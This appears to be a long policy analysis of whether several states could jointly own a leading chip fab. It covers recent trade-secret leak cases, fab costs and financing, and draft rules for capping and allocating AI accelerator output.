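A Samsung engineer named Park copied the recipe by hand before he left to join CXMT. According to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, he expected Samsung to notice if he copied files or took photographs, so he wrote in a notebook Samsung had issued. The notes filled twelve pages, at about fifty steps a page, so they can hardly have included every setting of every machine. But they covered equipment specifications, the sequence of steps and ways to improve the yield, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 96.3 Jack FM, and CXMT used them to reconstruct the process.

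Investigators discovered the leak by chance about six years later. In 2022, while searching a server in a separate case about leaked technology for film-deposition machines, they found photographs of Samsung's recipe, according to a Korean account of the trials (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). Someone at CXMT had photographed the paper despite Park's warning not to.

Kim, a former Samsung manager who became CXMT's first head of development, received six years and four months in prison in April 2026, after the Supreme Court ordered a retrial. Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports that the court also fined him 200 million won, about $145,000. Jeon received seven years the same week. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that an appeal court reduced Jeon's sentence to five years in October, because he had not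 worked directly on development and was helping as a witness in other cases. Park was still in China in September, wanted by Interpol. Prosecutors estimated the affair cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone.

The punishments look small beside what the engineers could earn. CXMT offered former Samsung staff at least double their previous salary after tax, and prosecutors say three members of a later development team each received between 1.5 and 3 billion won over four to six years. The judge at Jeon's first trial doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in Jeon's favour.

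#### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Shortly before he resigned, an employee of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary downloaded about 900 confidential files, which he kept on a USB drive and in personal online storage. He then joined UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing a DRAM process for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Son and colleagues report that in the United States, UMC admitted trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, while a criminal court acquitted Jinhua.

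UMC's position was much like that of the separate technology company in a joint fab, since it developed a process for a plant that Jinhua was to run. The case therefore illustrates the risk of the technology company bringing in someone else's secrets, rather than the risk of a leak. An owner that could not see the process would struggle to notice this.

Jinhua was acquitted in 2024, but its DRAM project had already stalled after the United States restricted exports to the company in October 2018 and American equipment makers withdrew their engineers. States that owned a joint fab could lose their suppliers in the same way because of a theft they knew nothing about, so they would want an independent check on where the technology came from.

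### What a thief can do with a recipe

Samsung's experience suggests that written recipes are worth guarding even though engineers remember much of the process. But most of the remaining defendants deny knowing that anyone had stolen the recipe, and argue that former Samsung engineers developed CXMT's process from their combined experience and memory. If they are right, a fab gains little by guarding its documents, since it cannot stop engineers from changing jobs.

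At his first trial, Jeon said that engineers could reconstruct the recipe from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible. Neither statement is good evidence, because Jeon had worked on equipment budgets and told the court that he had no experience of any process more advanced than 40 nanometres.

The order of events is better evidence. By Jeon's account, CXMT's first recipe was poor. Prosecutors say it had 536 steps and grew to 615 after the company hired an expert in ion implantation, the step that shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. 채 describes Park as a process architect, credits him with the rapid completion of the 615 steps, and adds that their order hardly changed afterwards. Park and the implantation expert may be the same man. Either way, a group of experienced Samsung engineers apparently could not complete the recipe until someone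 with recent knowledge of this process arrived. Park brought both his notes and his experience, so nobody can say exactly how much the notes contributed.

The recipe also made it safer to invest. In 2018 CXMT ordered all the equipment for its intended capacity at once, for 1.5 trillion won. Jeon testified that no company would do this without a recipe certain to work, and that the order had convinced him the process was Samsung's. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing it.

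Even so, CXMT took a long time to make the recipe work. It began mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, about seven years after Park copied the notes and five years later than planned. It also got technology by buying patents that came from the German firm Qimonda and hiring staff from several memory companies. It still lags in some products, including HBM3E, the stacked memory used in AI accelerators. *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026) cites a Reuters report that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, against about 70% at SK hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK hynix for each good one. HBM3E is newer than the product Park's notes described, so these yields reflect CXMT's general experience more than the stolen recipe.

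Companies have trouble moving even their own processes from one fab to another, and a thief would have to do it without the owner's help. For decades Intel followed a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which each new fab reproduced the equipment, settings and procedures of one that already worked, because small differences could reduce the yield. GlobalFoundries licensed a 14-nanometre process from Samsung in 2014 and, even with Samsung's help, took about two years to make chips with it in large quantities.

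A theft can still be profitable after a delay. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in early 2026, and 권 puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times the figure a year earlier. Memory was in short supply worldwide, and customers bought what they could get.

Access to machines explains much of the difference between CXMT and Jinhua. CXMT could buy equipment for a whole production line in 2018. Jinhua lost its American suppliers that same year and could not put its process into production as planned, however good its information was. Export controls have since become much stricter, and ASML may not sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. A stolen 2-nanometre recipe would therefore help few companies today, and those most likely to benefit already have similar machines, such as Samsung, Intel and Rapidus.

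Chip secrets differ from centrifuge secrets in who could use them. Pakistan had no enrichment industry when Khan returned home, but it could order the parts it needed from European firms. A leading fab's process secrets are most useful to another advanced chipmaker, and the governments that founded a joint fab would probably have such companies at home. Those companies may be more likely than a hostile country to exploit a leak.

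### Which owners and insiders a fab could exclude

Governments that owned a share of a joint fab only to get its chips would be the easiest to keep away from its process secrets, because they would have no engineers on site and no fab of their own in which to use a recipe. They could appoint an independent expert to examine yields, maintenance records and investment plans, and to report conclusions to them without revealing the process settings. The expert would be another insider, but one person with a narrow task is less of a risk than a team from each member state.

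Partners that buy the fab's chips, as Sony and Bosch do from the fabs they partly own, could also be kept from learning the process. They would see test results only for their own products. To protect its secrets, the fab would have to keep these partners' staff out of process and yield engineering, even when it was short of people and a partner offered to lend some.

An owner that makes advanced chips itself has both the ability and a reason to copy the plant's process. If that owner runs the plant, the other owners have to accept that it knows the process. If someone else runs the plant, that operator would have good reason to refuse the chipmaker as a partner, or to insist on sharing only a process that both already know.

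The fab could not keep its secrets from its process and yield engineers, and it would need some people who understood the whole process. Senior managers may know even more. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel. According to Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel (Correct)* (2025), TSMC thought it highly likely that he had passed on trade secrets, and it based the suit on an agreement not to work for a competitor. Prosecutors were investigating the accusation in April 2026, when it was still unproven.

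Ordinary security would have stopped some of the leaks. If TSMC had blocked home access to files on its newest process, Chen could not have photographed them in an engineer's house. A login that required more than a password would have made the borrowed password useless, and a limit on downloads might have caught the 900 files at Micron. Park's method is much harder to prevent, because an engineer with a legitimate reason to read a recipe can always write it down. The best protection against someone like him is to let very few people see all the steps at once.

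Joint ownership would make it harder to punish leakers. Taiwan could try everyone in the TSMC case because the defendants and the Tokyo Electron subsidiary were on its territory. South Korea has convicted Kim and Jeon but cannot reach Park in China, just as the Netherlands could not reach Khan in Pakistan. A joint fab's engineers would come from several member states and could go home to jobs with national chipmakers that their governments wanted to succeed. URENCO's treaties leave each state to investigate and prosecute breaches on its own territory. The founders of a fab would need to add a duty to investigate one another's complaints and hand over suspects, and to accept it before any of their own companies stood to gain from a leak.

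## Whether a jointly owned fab could pay its way

A jointly owned fab could probably cover its costs while AI chips remain scarce, as long as it used a recent process and ran close to full capacity. A slump in demand or the loss of a large partner would hurt it badly, because most of a fab's costs are fixed. An enrichment company also has high fixed costs, but it can start with a small plant and take decades to earn back the money. A fab's owners have to spend tens of billions of dollars before the first sale, and newer processes start to overtake theirs within a few years.

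### What a fab costs and how long it lasts

TSMC is spending $65 billion on its first three fabs in Arizona, or nearly $22 billion each, according to Focus Taiwan. It has pledged another $100 billion for three more fabs, two assembly plants and a research centre. The total of $165 billion comes to $27.5 billion per fab, including the other buildings. ESMC, TSMC's joint fab in Dresden, will use older processes, which need cheaper equipment. It will cost more than €10 billion and have a capacity of 480,000 wafers a year.

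Companies rarely publish the capacity of a single leading fab. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* relays an outsider's guess of about 40,000 wafers a month for one of Intel's newest production lines, which would match Dresden's capacity.

SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. ESMC's schedule fits this. TSMC broke ground in Dresden in August 2024, fDi Intelligence expects production to start by the end of 2027, and the fab should reach full capacity by 2029. A group of states would also need time to negotiate an ownership agreement before building.

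Depreciation spreads the cost of a plant over the years its owner expects to use it. TSMC depreciates its machinery over five years and its buildings over ten to twenty. The machinery often lasts longer than five years. By the start of 2026, TSMC had written off about 77% of the original price of the machinery it still owned, based on its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A company with growing investment could hardly reach that figure if it scrapped its machines after five years. TSMC is also converting equipment for 5-nanometre chips to make 3-nanometre ones, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Five years is therefore a cautious estimate of how long the equipment lasts, but it may be about right for how long a fab can sell to makers of AI accelerators without another large investment.

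A fab's owners can install equipment in phases, much as URENCO adds cascades, but even a small production line needs a complete set of very expensive machines.

Depreciation made up 42% of TSMC's production costs in the first half of 2026, and staff another 19%. Neither falls much when machines stand idle, so TSMC tries to keep its machines running. TSMC (2026) told its shareholders that it shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025 from a capacity of just over 17 million. That puts its utilisation at a little under 88%, but the figure is rough because it combines old and new fabs. TSMC attributes its high utilisation to its variety of customers. It made 12,682 products for 534 customers that year, so a slump in one market did not leave its fabs idle. A fab that made only AI accelerators for a few countries would not have other markets to protect it from a slump.

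Research would be even harder to pay for. TSMC spent NT$140.9 billion on it in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $9 billion a year, or roughly $600 for each wafer it ships. A joint fab making 540,000 wafers a year would have to spend more than $16,000 per wafer to match TSMC's total. It would not need all 305 of TSMC's technologies, but it could still hardly afford to develop a leading process alone. Its owners would have to license one or bring in an operator that already had one.

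### How existing joint fabs raise their money

No fab has several states as its main owners, but companies have tried different ways of sharing the cost of one. Rapidus, which has the backing of one state, is the closest to a publicly owned advanced fab.

| Venture | Owners | Main sources of money | Who bears the cost of idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC, Dresden | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | Shareholders and a German grant | The venture, and so its owners |
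| JASM, Kumamoto | TSMC 73%; Sony, Denso and Toyota the rest | Shareholders and Japanese grants | The venture, and so its owners |
| Flash Ventures, Japan | Kioxia 50.1%, Sandisk 49.9% | The partners' loans and prepayments, and leases they guarantee | Each partner pays half of the fixed costs |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | The Japanese state and more than 30 companies | Mostly the Japanese state | Mostly the Japanese state |

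#### Grants in Dresden and Kumamoto

Germany is giving ESMC €5 billion, up to half the cost of the fab, but owns no shares. According to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024), ESMC has to accept orders from any customer, share unexpectedly high profits with Germany and give priority to urgent European orders in a supply crisis in return for the aid. The Commission concluded that the companies would not have built the fab without it.

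ESMC had no revenue in 2025, but JASM had been producing since the end of 2024. In its first full year, JASM made an operating loss of NT$14.2 billion on revenue of NT$14.8 billion (about $470 million), so its operating costs were nearly twice its revenue. TSMC reports that its Arizona subsidiary, which started volume production at about the same time, made an operating profit of NT$5.4 billion on revenue of NT$66.8 billion.

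TSMC owns all of the Arizona business, but ownership probably explains little of the difference. Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips, which were in high demand, while JASM's first fab makes older types. The accounts do not include JASM's utilisation, so readers cannot use them to separate the effect of weak demand from the normal cost of starting a fab. TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips in JASM's second fab from 2028.

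Fabs outside Taiwan also cost TSMC more to run. On a call with investors, TSMC said it expects them to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later (transcript in AllMind, 2026).

Grants help, but they arrive irregularly. TSMC received NT$151.4 billion from the United States, Japan, Germany and China in 2024 and 2025, Taiwan News reports. In the first half of 2026 it received NT$0.6 billion, down from NT$67.1 billion a year earlier. A single fab that relied on grants to pay its bills could not absorb such a drop, though TSMC easily could.

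#### Shared costs at Kioxia and Sandisk

Kioxia and Sandisk have the arrangement most like Eurodif's. Each is entitled to about half the output of their joint ventures, at cost plus a small markup. Sandisk's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, states that the company must pay half of the ventures' fixed costs even if it buys no wafers. It pays variable costs, such as materials, only for the wafers it orders. When the ventures cannot pay for new equipment from their own income, each partner must supply about half the money.

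Sandisk estimated that it could lose up to $2.9 billion in total on these commitments, not counting lost profits. As of July 2026, it had lent the ventures $577 million and guaranteed $923 million of their equipment leases. It had also prepaid $840 million towards buildings, an amount the ventures will deduct from its future wafer bills.

The partners also restrict how much flash memory they may make elsewhere, which helps keep the joint fabs full. The fabs have usually run at about 100% of capacity, but Sandisk's business used less than its share when demand for memory was weak:

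| Fiscal year | Sandisk's charge for unused capacity | Revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $249 million | $6.7 billion | $0.7 billion loss |
| 2025 | $75 million | $7.4 billion | $1.6 billion loss |
| 2026 | $11 million | $20.2 billion | $11.4 billion profit |

The duty to pay for idle machines was a burden in 2024, but the same agreement guaranteed Sandisk half the output when memory became scarce. In January 2026 Sandisk agreed to pay Kioxia another $1.2 billion by 2029 for manufacturing and continued supply until the end of 2034. Two companies that sell the same product can therefore keep such a commitment through a bad market. It is less certain that several governments could, since they would have to explain the payments to voters and might lose office before the market recovered.

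#### Guaranteed orders and advance payments

Owners can also choose to guarantee only part of a fab's orders. TSMC and NXP own SSMC, an older fab in Singapore, and together they must buy at least 70% of its capacity. TSMC does not have to buy more than 28% of the capacity. If either owner fails to buy its part and utilisation falls below an agreed level, that owner must pay SSMC's unavoidable costs. Neither had defaulted by June 2026. SSMC can sell the remaining 30% to anyone.

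Customers sometimes pay in advance to reserve capacity. In June 2026, TSMC held NT$234 billion (about $7.5 billion) of such payments, a third of the price of one Arizona fab. This money would be harder for a new joint fab to raise, because customers have little reason to pay for capacity at a plant that has never produced a working chip.

A fab benefits much less from customers with a right to buy its output than from customers with a duty to buy it. Since 1987, Taiwan's government has been entitled to use up to 35% of TSMC's capacity, as long as this does not harm commitments to other customers. The government was not using this right in June 2026. States that wanted only such an option would have a secure supply in an emergency, but other customers would have to pay for the fab in the meantime.

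#### Public money at Rapidus

By April 2026 Japan's support for Rapidus had reached ¥2.454 trillion, about $15 billion, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). That was fourteen times what private shareholders had invested: eight companies put in ¥7.3 billion at the start, and 32 companies added ¥167.6 billion in early 2026, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Rapidus Secures ¥267.6 Billion to Advance 2nm Semiconductor Production*.

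The Japanese government bought another ¥150 billion of Rapidus shares in June (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus*, 2026). According to TrendForce, it also intends to exchange factory buildings and equipment it has paid for, worth several hundred billion yen, for more shares. Rapidus is still seeking about ¥1 trillion more in private share capital and over ¥2 trillion in other private finance, Argus Media reports. It plans to begin mass production in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027.

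The best financial argument for joint ownership is that several states could split a bill of this size. But private investors have so far left most of the risk to the Japanese state, and they would probably expect a group of governments to bear most of it too.

### What idle capacity does to the cost of a wafer

The following example is illustrative. It assumes a fab that costs $25 billion, between the two averages for Arizona, and can make 600,000 wafers a year. Its owners write off the whole cost over five years:

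$25 billion ÷ 5 years = $5 billion a year

At 90% utilisation: $5 billion ÷ 540,000 wafers = about $9,260 per wafer

At 60% utilisation: $5 billion ÷ 360,000 wafers = about $13,890 per wafer

If a partner taking 23% of the output at 90% utilisation stops buying and nobody replaces it, the fab sells only 415,800 wafers, and the capital cost of each rises to about $12,030.

These figures leave out wages, materials, electricity, research and interest, and they would change with different assumptions. If the fab could make only 480,000 wafers a year, like ESMC, the cost at 90% would be about $11,570. If instead $5 billion of the price were for buildings that the owners wrote off over twenty years, it would be about $7,870.

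A slow start would also raise the capital cost per wafer. A fab that ran at 40% of capacity in its first year, 70% in its second and 90% in the next three would average about $10,960 per wafer, 18% more than one that ran at 90% from the start.

Grants can hide the cost of idle machines. TSMC subtracts grants from the recorded cost of a plant, which lowers its depreciation. If grants paid for half of the fab in the example, its recorded capital cost at 60% utilisation would be about $6,940 per wafer, less than that of an unsubsidised fab at 90%. The subsidised fab would look more efficient in its accounts despite using less of its capacity.

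### If one partner stops buying

Under a take-or-pay contract, the partner with the 23% share would still owe its part of the fixed costs, $1.15 billion a year for capital alone. The other partners would continue to pay about $9,260 per wafer. The contract should treat variable costs separately, as Kioxia and Sandisk do, because the fab spends less on materials when it makes fewer wafers.

This works only if the absent partner pays. A company that defaults usually has assets that creditors can seize, but a state can claim immunity in foreign courts. After Iran cancelled its orders, Eurodif could freeze Iranian money only because a French agency happened to owe Iran a large debt. The founders of a fab could create similar security by asking each state to deposit a year's fixed costs with a bank outside both its own territory and the host's. In the example, the deposit would cover the capital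 charge while the fab looked for other customers.

The effect of a partner's departure would also depend on how the partners had raised the money. If the departing state had already paid $5.75 billion for its 23% of the fab, the other partners would not have to repay that money, but they would lose the state's contribution to running costs and to the next generation of machines. If the fab had borrowed the money instead, its lenders would expect repayment on time, and the remaining partners would have to cover the departing state's share or risk losing the plant.

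A fab that sold on the open market would have to find buyers for about 124,000 wafers a year. It might find them quickly during a shortage. At other times it would have to offer a discount and wait, because new customers often need a year or more to adapt a chip to another fab's process. If the new buyers paid only $5,000 per wafer towards the capital cost, the cost for the remaining partners would be about $10,530, which is higher than before but much lower than if the machines sat idle.

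SSMC's arrangement would reduce both risks. In the example, guaranteed purchases of 70% of capacity would come to 420,000 wafers. If the states backing the guarantee honored it, the fab could recover its capital cost by charging those buyers about $11,900 per wafer, even if it sold nothing else. Further sales would let it lower that price or earn a profit.

### If demand falls everywhere

A downturn is more dangerous than one partner's departure because there may be nobody to take over the unwanted wafers the way France took over part of Italy's share of Eurodif. If every owner of a fab needed fewer chips, take-or-pay would keep the fab solvent by making governments pay for chips they did not want. Those governments would be tempted to renegotiate, or to take the chips and resell them cheaply, which would push prices down further.

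Open sales would fail sooner. Other fabs would also have spare capacity, and those with fully written-off machines could charge little more than their running costs and still report a profit. A joint fab in its first five years could not match their prices without reporting an accounting loss, and if it had borrowed heavily it might run out of cash.

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in 2026, and TechSoda, reporting on TSMC's first-quarter results, expected supply to remain tight for another three years. But a fab approved at the end of 2026 would reach full production between 2029 and 2031, when the shortage might be over. Asked whether the demand was real, TSMC's Wei answered, "I am also very nervous about it", according to 3DTested. TSMC still planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, but it can slow its spending if orders weaken. The owners of a single half-built fab would have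 to finish it or lose most of what they had spent.

The states might prefer to keep some capacity idle as insurance against a war or an embargo, in which case they should treat the cost as a security expense and pay it openly. In the example, running at 60% utilisation instead of 90% would cost about $1.67 billion a year, which is the share of the capital cost that the missing wafers would have covered.

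### What a production limit would cost

A limit on output, whoever sets it, has the same effect on the accounts as a downturn. If the limit allowed only 360,000 wafers a year, the fab would again be at 60% and somebody would have to cover the $1.67 billion:

| Who pays | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The fab's customers, through higher prices | About $4,630 more per wafer | They leave if another fab can make their chips |
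| All buyers of AI chips in the member states, through a levy | $1.67 billion a year, spread over imported chips as well | They can put their data centres in countries without the levy |
| The member states | $1.67 billion a year, of which a 23% partner would pay about $380 million | Finance ministries have a reason to press for a higher limit |

Raising prices may be the easiest solution for AI accelerators. If each wafer yields thirty working accelerators, the extra cost is about $154 per chip, while leading accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Makers of cheap chips for cars or appliances could not absorb such an increase as easily. Even for accelerators, a price rise works only if customers have no good alternative. If some left, the fab would have to spread its fixed costs over still fewer wafers and raise its price again.

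A levy on only the fab's own chips would raise their price, and customers could avoid it by ordering from a foreign fab. The levy would therefore need to cover imported chips as well. This would be fairer to the joint fab, but foreign producers and their governments would probably object to paying for a plant that competes with them.

The states could avoid much of the expense by agreeing on the limit before they ordered the equipment. A fab with a capacity of 400,000 wafers would make 360,000 at 90% utilisation. If its price fell in proportion to its size, it would cost $16.7 billion and its capital cost per wafer would be the same $9,260 as before. The saving would be smaller in practice because a fab half the size needs more than half the research and managers. A limit that stopped the partners from building a second fab would also cost less than one that made them turn off machines they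 had already bought.

### Whether a fab without rivals would need to be efficient

A joint fab would not have to match TSMC's costs to survive at current prices. TSMC's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 67%, so it spent about $33 on production for every $100 of sales. A fab with production costs 50% higher could charge the same prices and still have about $50 left for research, overheads and profit. But TSMC could cut its prices and remain profitable, while the joint fab would soon start losing money.

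This threat would disappear if the member states excluded other suppliers, or if an international agreement gave one joint fab all production of AI accelerators. Customers would have to pay the fab's prices or do without, so it could cover the cost of idle machines and waste without being competitive. It would also have less reason to raise its yield, bargain with suppliers or develop better chips. Slower progress might suit governments that want to restrain AI, but they would gain nothing from paying more for the same chips.

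Owners that buy the fab's output have some reason to keep its costs down, because they pay them. That incentive weakens when they can pass the costs on to their own customers or to taxpayers. A percentage markup would also reward the fab for inefficiency. With a 5% markup, it would earn $463 on the capital cost of a wafer at 90% utilisation and nearly $700 at 60%. A fixed fee per working chip would avoid this problem.

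Japan has tried to give Rapidus commercial discipline by limiting the state's voting power. According to Adnkronos' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*, the state normally holds no more than 11.5% of the votes but could take up to 40% if management deteriorated, a limit that rose to 60% after it invested more in June. The state can also veto major decisions. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* reports concern that these powers could undermine the private companies' management. The threat of intervention may discourage waste, but managers may also conclude that a state with so much money in the company will not let it fail.

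A regulator could instead set a maximum price for several years and let the fab keep part of what it saves. If the fab then cut its costs by $1,000 per wafer, it would gain up to $540 million a year at 90% utilisation until the next review. The regulator would need to know what an efficient fab costs, but would have no rival fabs to compare it with. The owners could solve this by having different operators run two smaller fabs, though they would lose some economies of scale. Otherwise they would have to rely on an independent expert.

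The host state should not choose that expert alone. It would gain jobs and contracts from high spending, as France did at Eurodif, while its partners would mostly just bear the cost. The partners would have more reason to question costs, but they could do so only if the founding agreement gave them the right to inspect the accounts and reject large contracts.

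## Who would control a jointly owned fab's output and customers

URENCO's governments could refuse exports and Eurodif's host government could refuse deliveries, but nobody capped how much uranium either company enriched. States that wanted a joint fab to limit the supply of AI accelerators would have to set the limit themselves. They would also have to decide what happens to production when they disagree.

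### What people have proposed

There are few detailed plans for several states to jointly own AI chip production. Individual governments have bought stakes in chipmakers. Japan has invested heavily in Rapidus, and the United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025. Under most international plans, states would share AI models or data centres, or monitor chips that private companies make.

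Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress, offers one of the most specific plans for joint ownership. Nine countries would found a project, modelled on the international satellite consortium Intelsat, to build AI that can do almost any economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, and later members and other countries would hold the rest. Members could buy frontier chips, but the project would not own fabs. Forethought also suggests that governments promise large chip orders in advance and persuade TSMC and ASML to expand, so the plan would probably increase chip production.

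*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a plan for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would develop advanced models together. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. According to Uppsala University (2026), the hard part has been pooling computing power and energy, because training a leading model meant gathering huge numbers of chips in one place.

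Export controls restrict where chips may go after they are made, and chip tracking records where they are. Unlike joint ownership, neither gives a government a share in the plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips, while the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together in a joint project.

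*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. It would let a council, at first made up of the United States and China, limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year. Owners could still replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but the limit would stop a country from building up a stockpile before it left the agreement. Chips and data centres could stay in private hands.

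A cap therefore does not require joint ownership. Ownership could still help by giving governments a right to see the fab's accounts and test records, a reason to place their own staff there, and a share of the profits if scarcity raised prices.

URENCO and Eurodif seem to have had little influence on these plans. Forethought prefers Intelsat, the *Blueprint* cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, and Belfield borrows from the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds nuclear models mainly in proposals for safety standards, monitoring and verification. The enrichment companies are more helpful on questions of ownership, but they had a different aim.

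### Why the enrichment ventures had no cap

URENCO's founding governments wanted to expand enrichment. The preamble to their treaty stresses the rapid growth they expected in nuclear power and the importance of building substantial enrichment capacity in Europe. The treaty requires URENCO to try to meet every order from the three countries, and none of its seventeen articles limits output. The governments' Joint Committee can refuse a site for a major plant and take "appropriate measures" if technical or economic changes affect the business. The governments might have used either power to slow construction, but the treaty set no output target for them to enforce.

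Eurodif's members sized their plant to the fuel they expected to need, and their take-or-pay contracts encouraged them to use its output.

Neither venture could have restricted the world's supply anyway. Members could continue their own research, and although the Treaty of Almelo prevented URENCO's founders from running rival commercial centrifuge plants, it did not cover other enrichment methods. Outsiders could build whatever they liked. The IAEA group's figures for 2005 show how little a cap on the two companies would have achieved:

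URENCO 6 million + Eurodif 10.8 million = 16.8 million SWU a year

World capacity if both had halved theirs: 50 million − 8.4 million = 41.6 million SWU

World demand was about 38 million SWU, so the remaining plants could still have met it.

The nuclear industry made one agreement to hold back capacity, but it concerned reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. In 1971 British, French and German companies founded United Reprocessors because they feared that too many plants would ruin the business. They planned to divide the European market between the British and French plants until these were full, and then a large German plant would take over. Scheinman reports that the group soon persuaded the Germans to postpone their plant, which later ran into environmental and anti-nuclear opposition. When forecasts changed from a surplus of capacity to a shortage, the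 group allocated the available capacity.

United Reprocessors owned no plants, and its members restrained themselves to protect their income. Their agreement still delayed a sensitive plant, so a limit can work without a common safety goal if every participant expects to gain. Relying on that expectation would be unwise for AI chips, because the companies would lose interest in restraint whenever demand rose.

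Scheinman also discusses critics' fear that multinational ownership would speed up the construction of dangerous plants, since promoters could say that the risks were under control. This objection applies directly to a joint fab. Scheinman answered that states sharing the losses would examine a project more carefully than one state pursuing prestige. During an AI chip shortage, though, the critics have the better argument, because partners would expect profits rather than losses, and the fab would add to the world's supply unless it replaced other capacity.

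### Draft rules for a capped fab

The rules below are for a fab whose owners want both a share of the chips and a limit on how many are made. As in the earlier example, the fab can make 600,000 wafers a year, but its owners allow only 360,000. At thirty working accelerators per wafer, those 360,000 wafers would yield 10.8 million chips a year.

#### Total output

The members would unanimously set the ceiling for three years at a time, measured in computing power. The MIRI draft expresses its limits on data centres in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. If each of the fab's chips matched two H100s, its yearly output would be 21.6 million H100-equivalents. If a new design matched four, the same number of chips would supply 43.2 million, so a ceiling on chips or wafers would have allowed computing power to double.

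A ceiling on computing power has the opposite problem. With the better design, the fab could make only 180,000 wafers, 30% of its capacity, and the owners would pay for many more idle machines. They should expect to lower wafer production with each generation and size the plant accordingly.

Inspectors could check that the fab stays within an agreed ceiling on output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes fab inspections to confirm that a plant makes no more than an agreed number of chips, or only authorised designs. Modern accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Inspectors could also compare deliveries of this memory with the number of finished chips.

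There is no precedent for such a ceiling at URENCO or Eurodif.

#### Customers

The member states would have to unanimously approve every customer, including those in their own countries, for a fixed period and a stated use. A member that refused would have to cite a security reason from a set list, and if no member objected within sixty days, the customer could buy.

URENCO's Joint Committee is a good precedent for vetting customers abroad, but it has no general vote on customers at home. A fab that copied this would leave some of its largest buyers unchecked. The MIRI draft is also lenient inside the group, with a presumption of approval for chip sales among members and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders.

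Approval would have to cover the chips' users as well as their buyers, because a data centre can rent computing power to a foreign customer without moving any chips. A power station cannot lend out its fuel in this way. The MIRI draft allows such computing rentals to countries outside the agreement as long as inspectors monitor the chips, and its commentary mentions a ban as a stricter alternative.

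#### Division of the chips

Each member could buy a share of the output equal to its share of the investment. If the ceiling on output fell, every allocation would fall by the same proportion. A member could return unwanted chips to the common pool, but could resell them only to customers the other members had approved.

Eurodif is the precedent for dividing output by investment. URENCO's duty to try to meet all its members' orders would not work under a ceiling, because a supply of 10.8 million chips cannot fill orders for 15 million. Italy had to pay for Eurodif output it could not use. The right to return chips would spare members that problem if another approved customer wanted the chips.

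Allocating output by investment favours rich countries, and this would matter more than it did for uranium because chips would be scarce. The members could reserve part of the output for countries that accept the rules but cannot afford a share. Forethought sets aside 10% of its project's equity for countries in good standing, dividing half of it equally and half by population. A similar reserve here would be 1.08 million chips a year and would give outsiders a reason to accept the ceiling.

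#### Other fabs

Members could own other fabs, but all AI accelerators made at those fabs would count towards a common ceiling. Otherwise, a government could vote to limit output at the joint plant while expanding production at home.

Scheinman suggested that multinational ventures could require members to give up parallel national plants for as long as the joint one supplied them reliably, promptly and at a competitive price. This supply condition is sensible for chips too, because a country that closed a fab would need years to replace it. The Treaty of Almelo is a partial precedent for limiting parallel national plants, since it restricts commercial centrifuge work outside URENCO, but Eurodif offers no precedent.

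Fabs outside the venture, especially TSMC's, are the larger difficulty, because a cap on the joint fab's output would mean little if TSMC could fill every order the joint fab turned away. Neither of the two most detailed plans gives Taiwan a founding seat. Forethought leaves Taiwan out in the hope that China will join. The MIRI draft suggests an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

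The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could succeed without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, fabs and access to cloud computing. That may be true while production is so concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret fab could not make leading AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex. But a competitor could build fabs openly, and China already has the beginnings of its own supply chain.

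#### Military use

A member could use up to 5% of its own allocation for defence and would have to declare the total. Using more would require the consent of all the other members. No member could pass chips to another country's armed forces.

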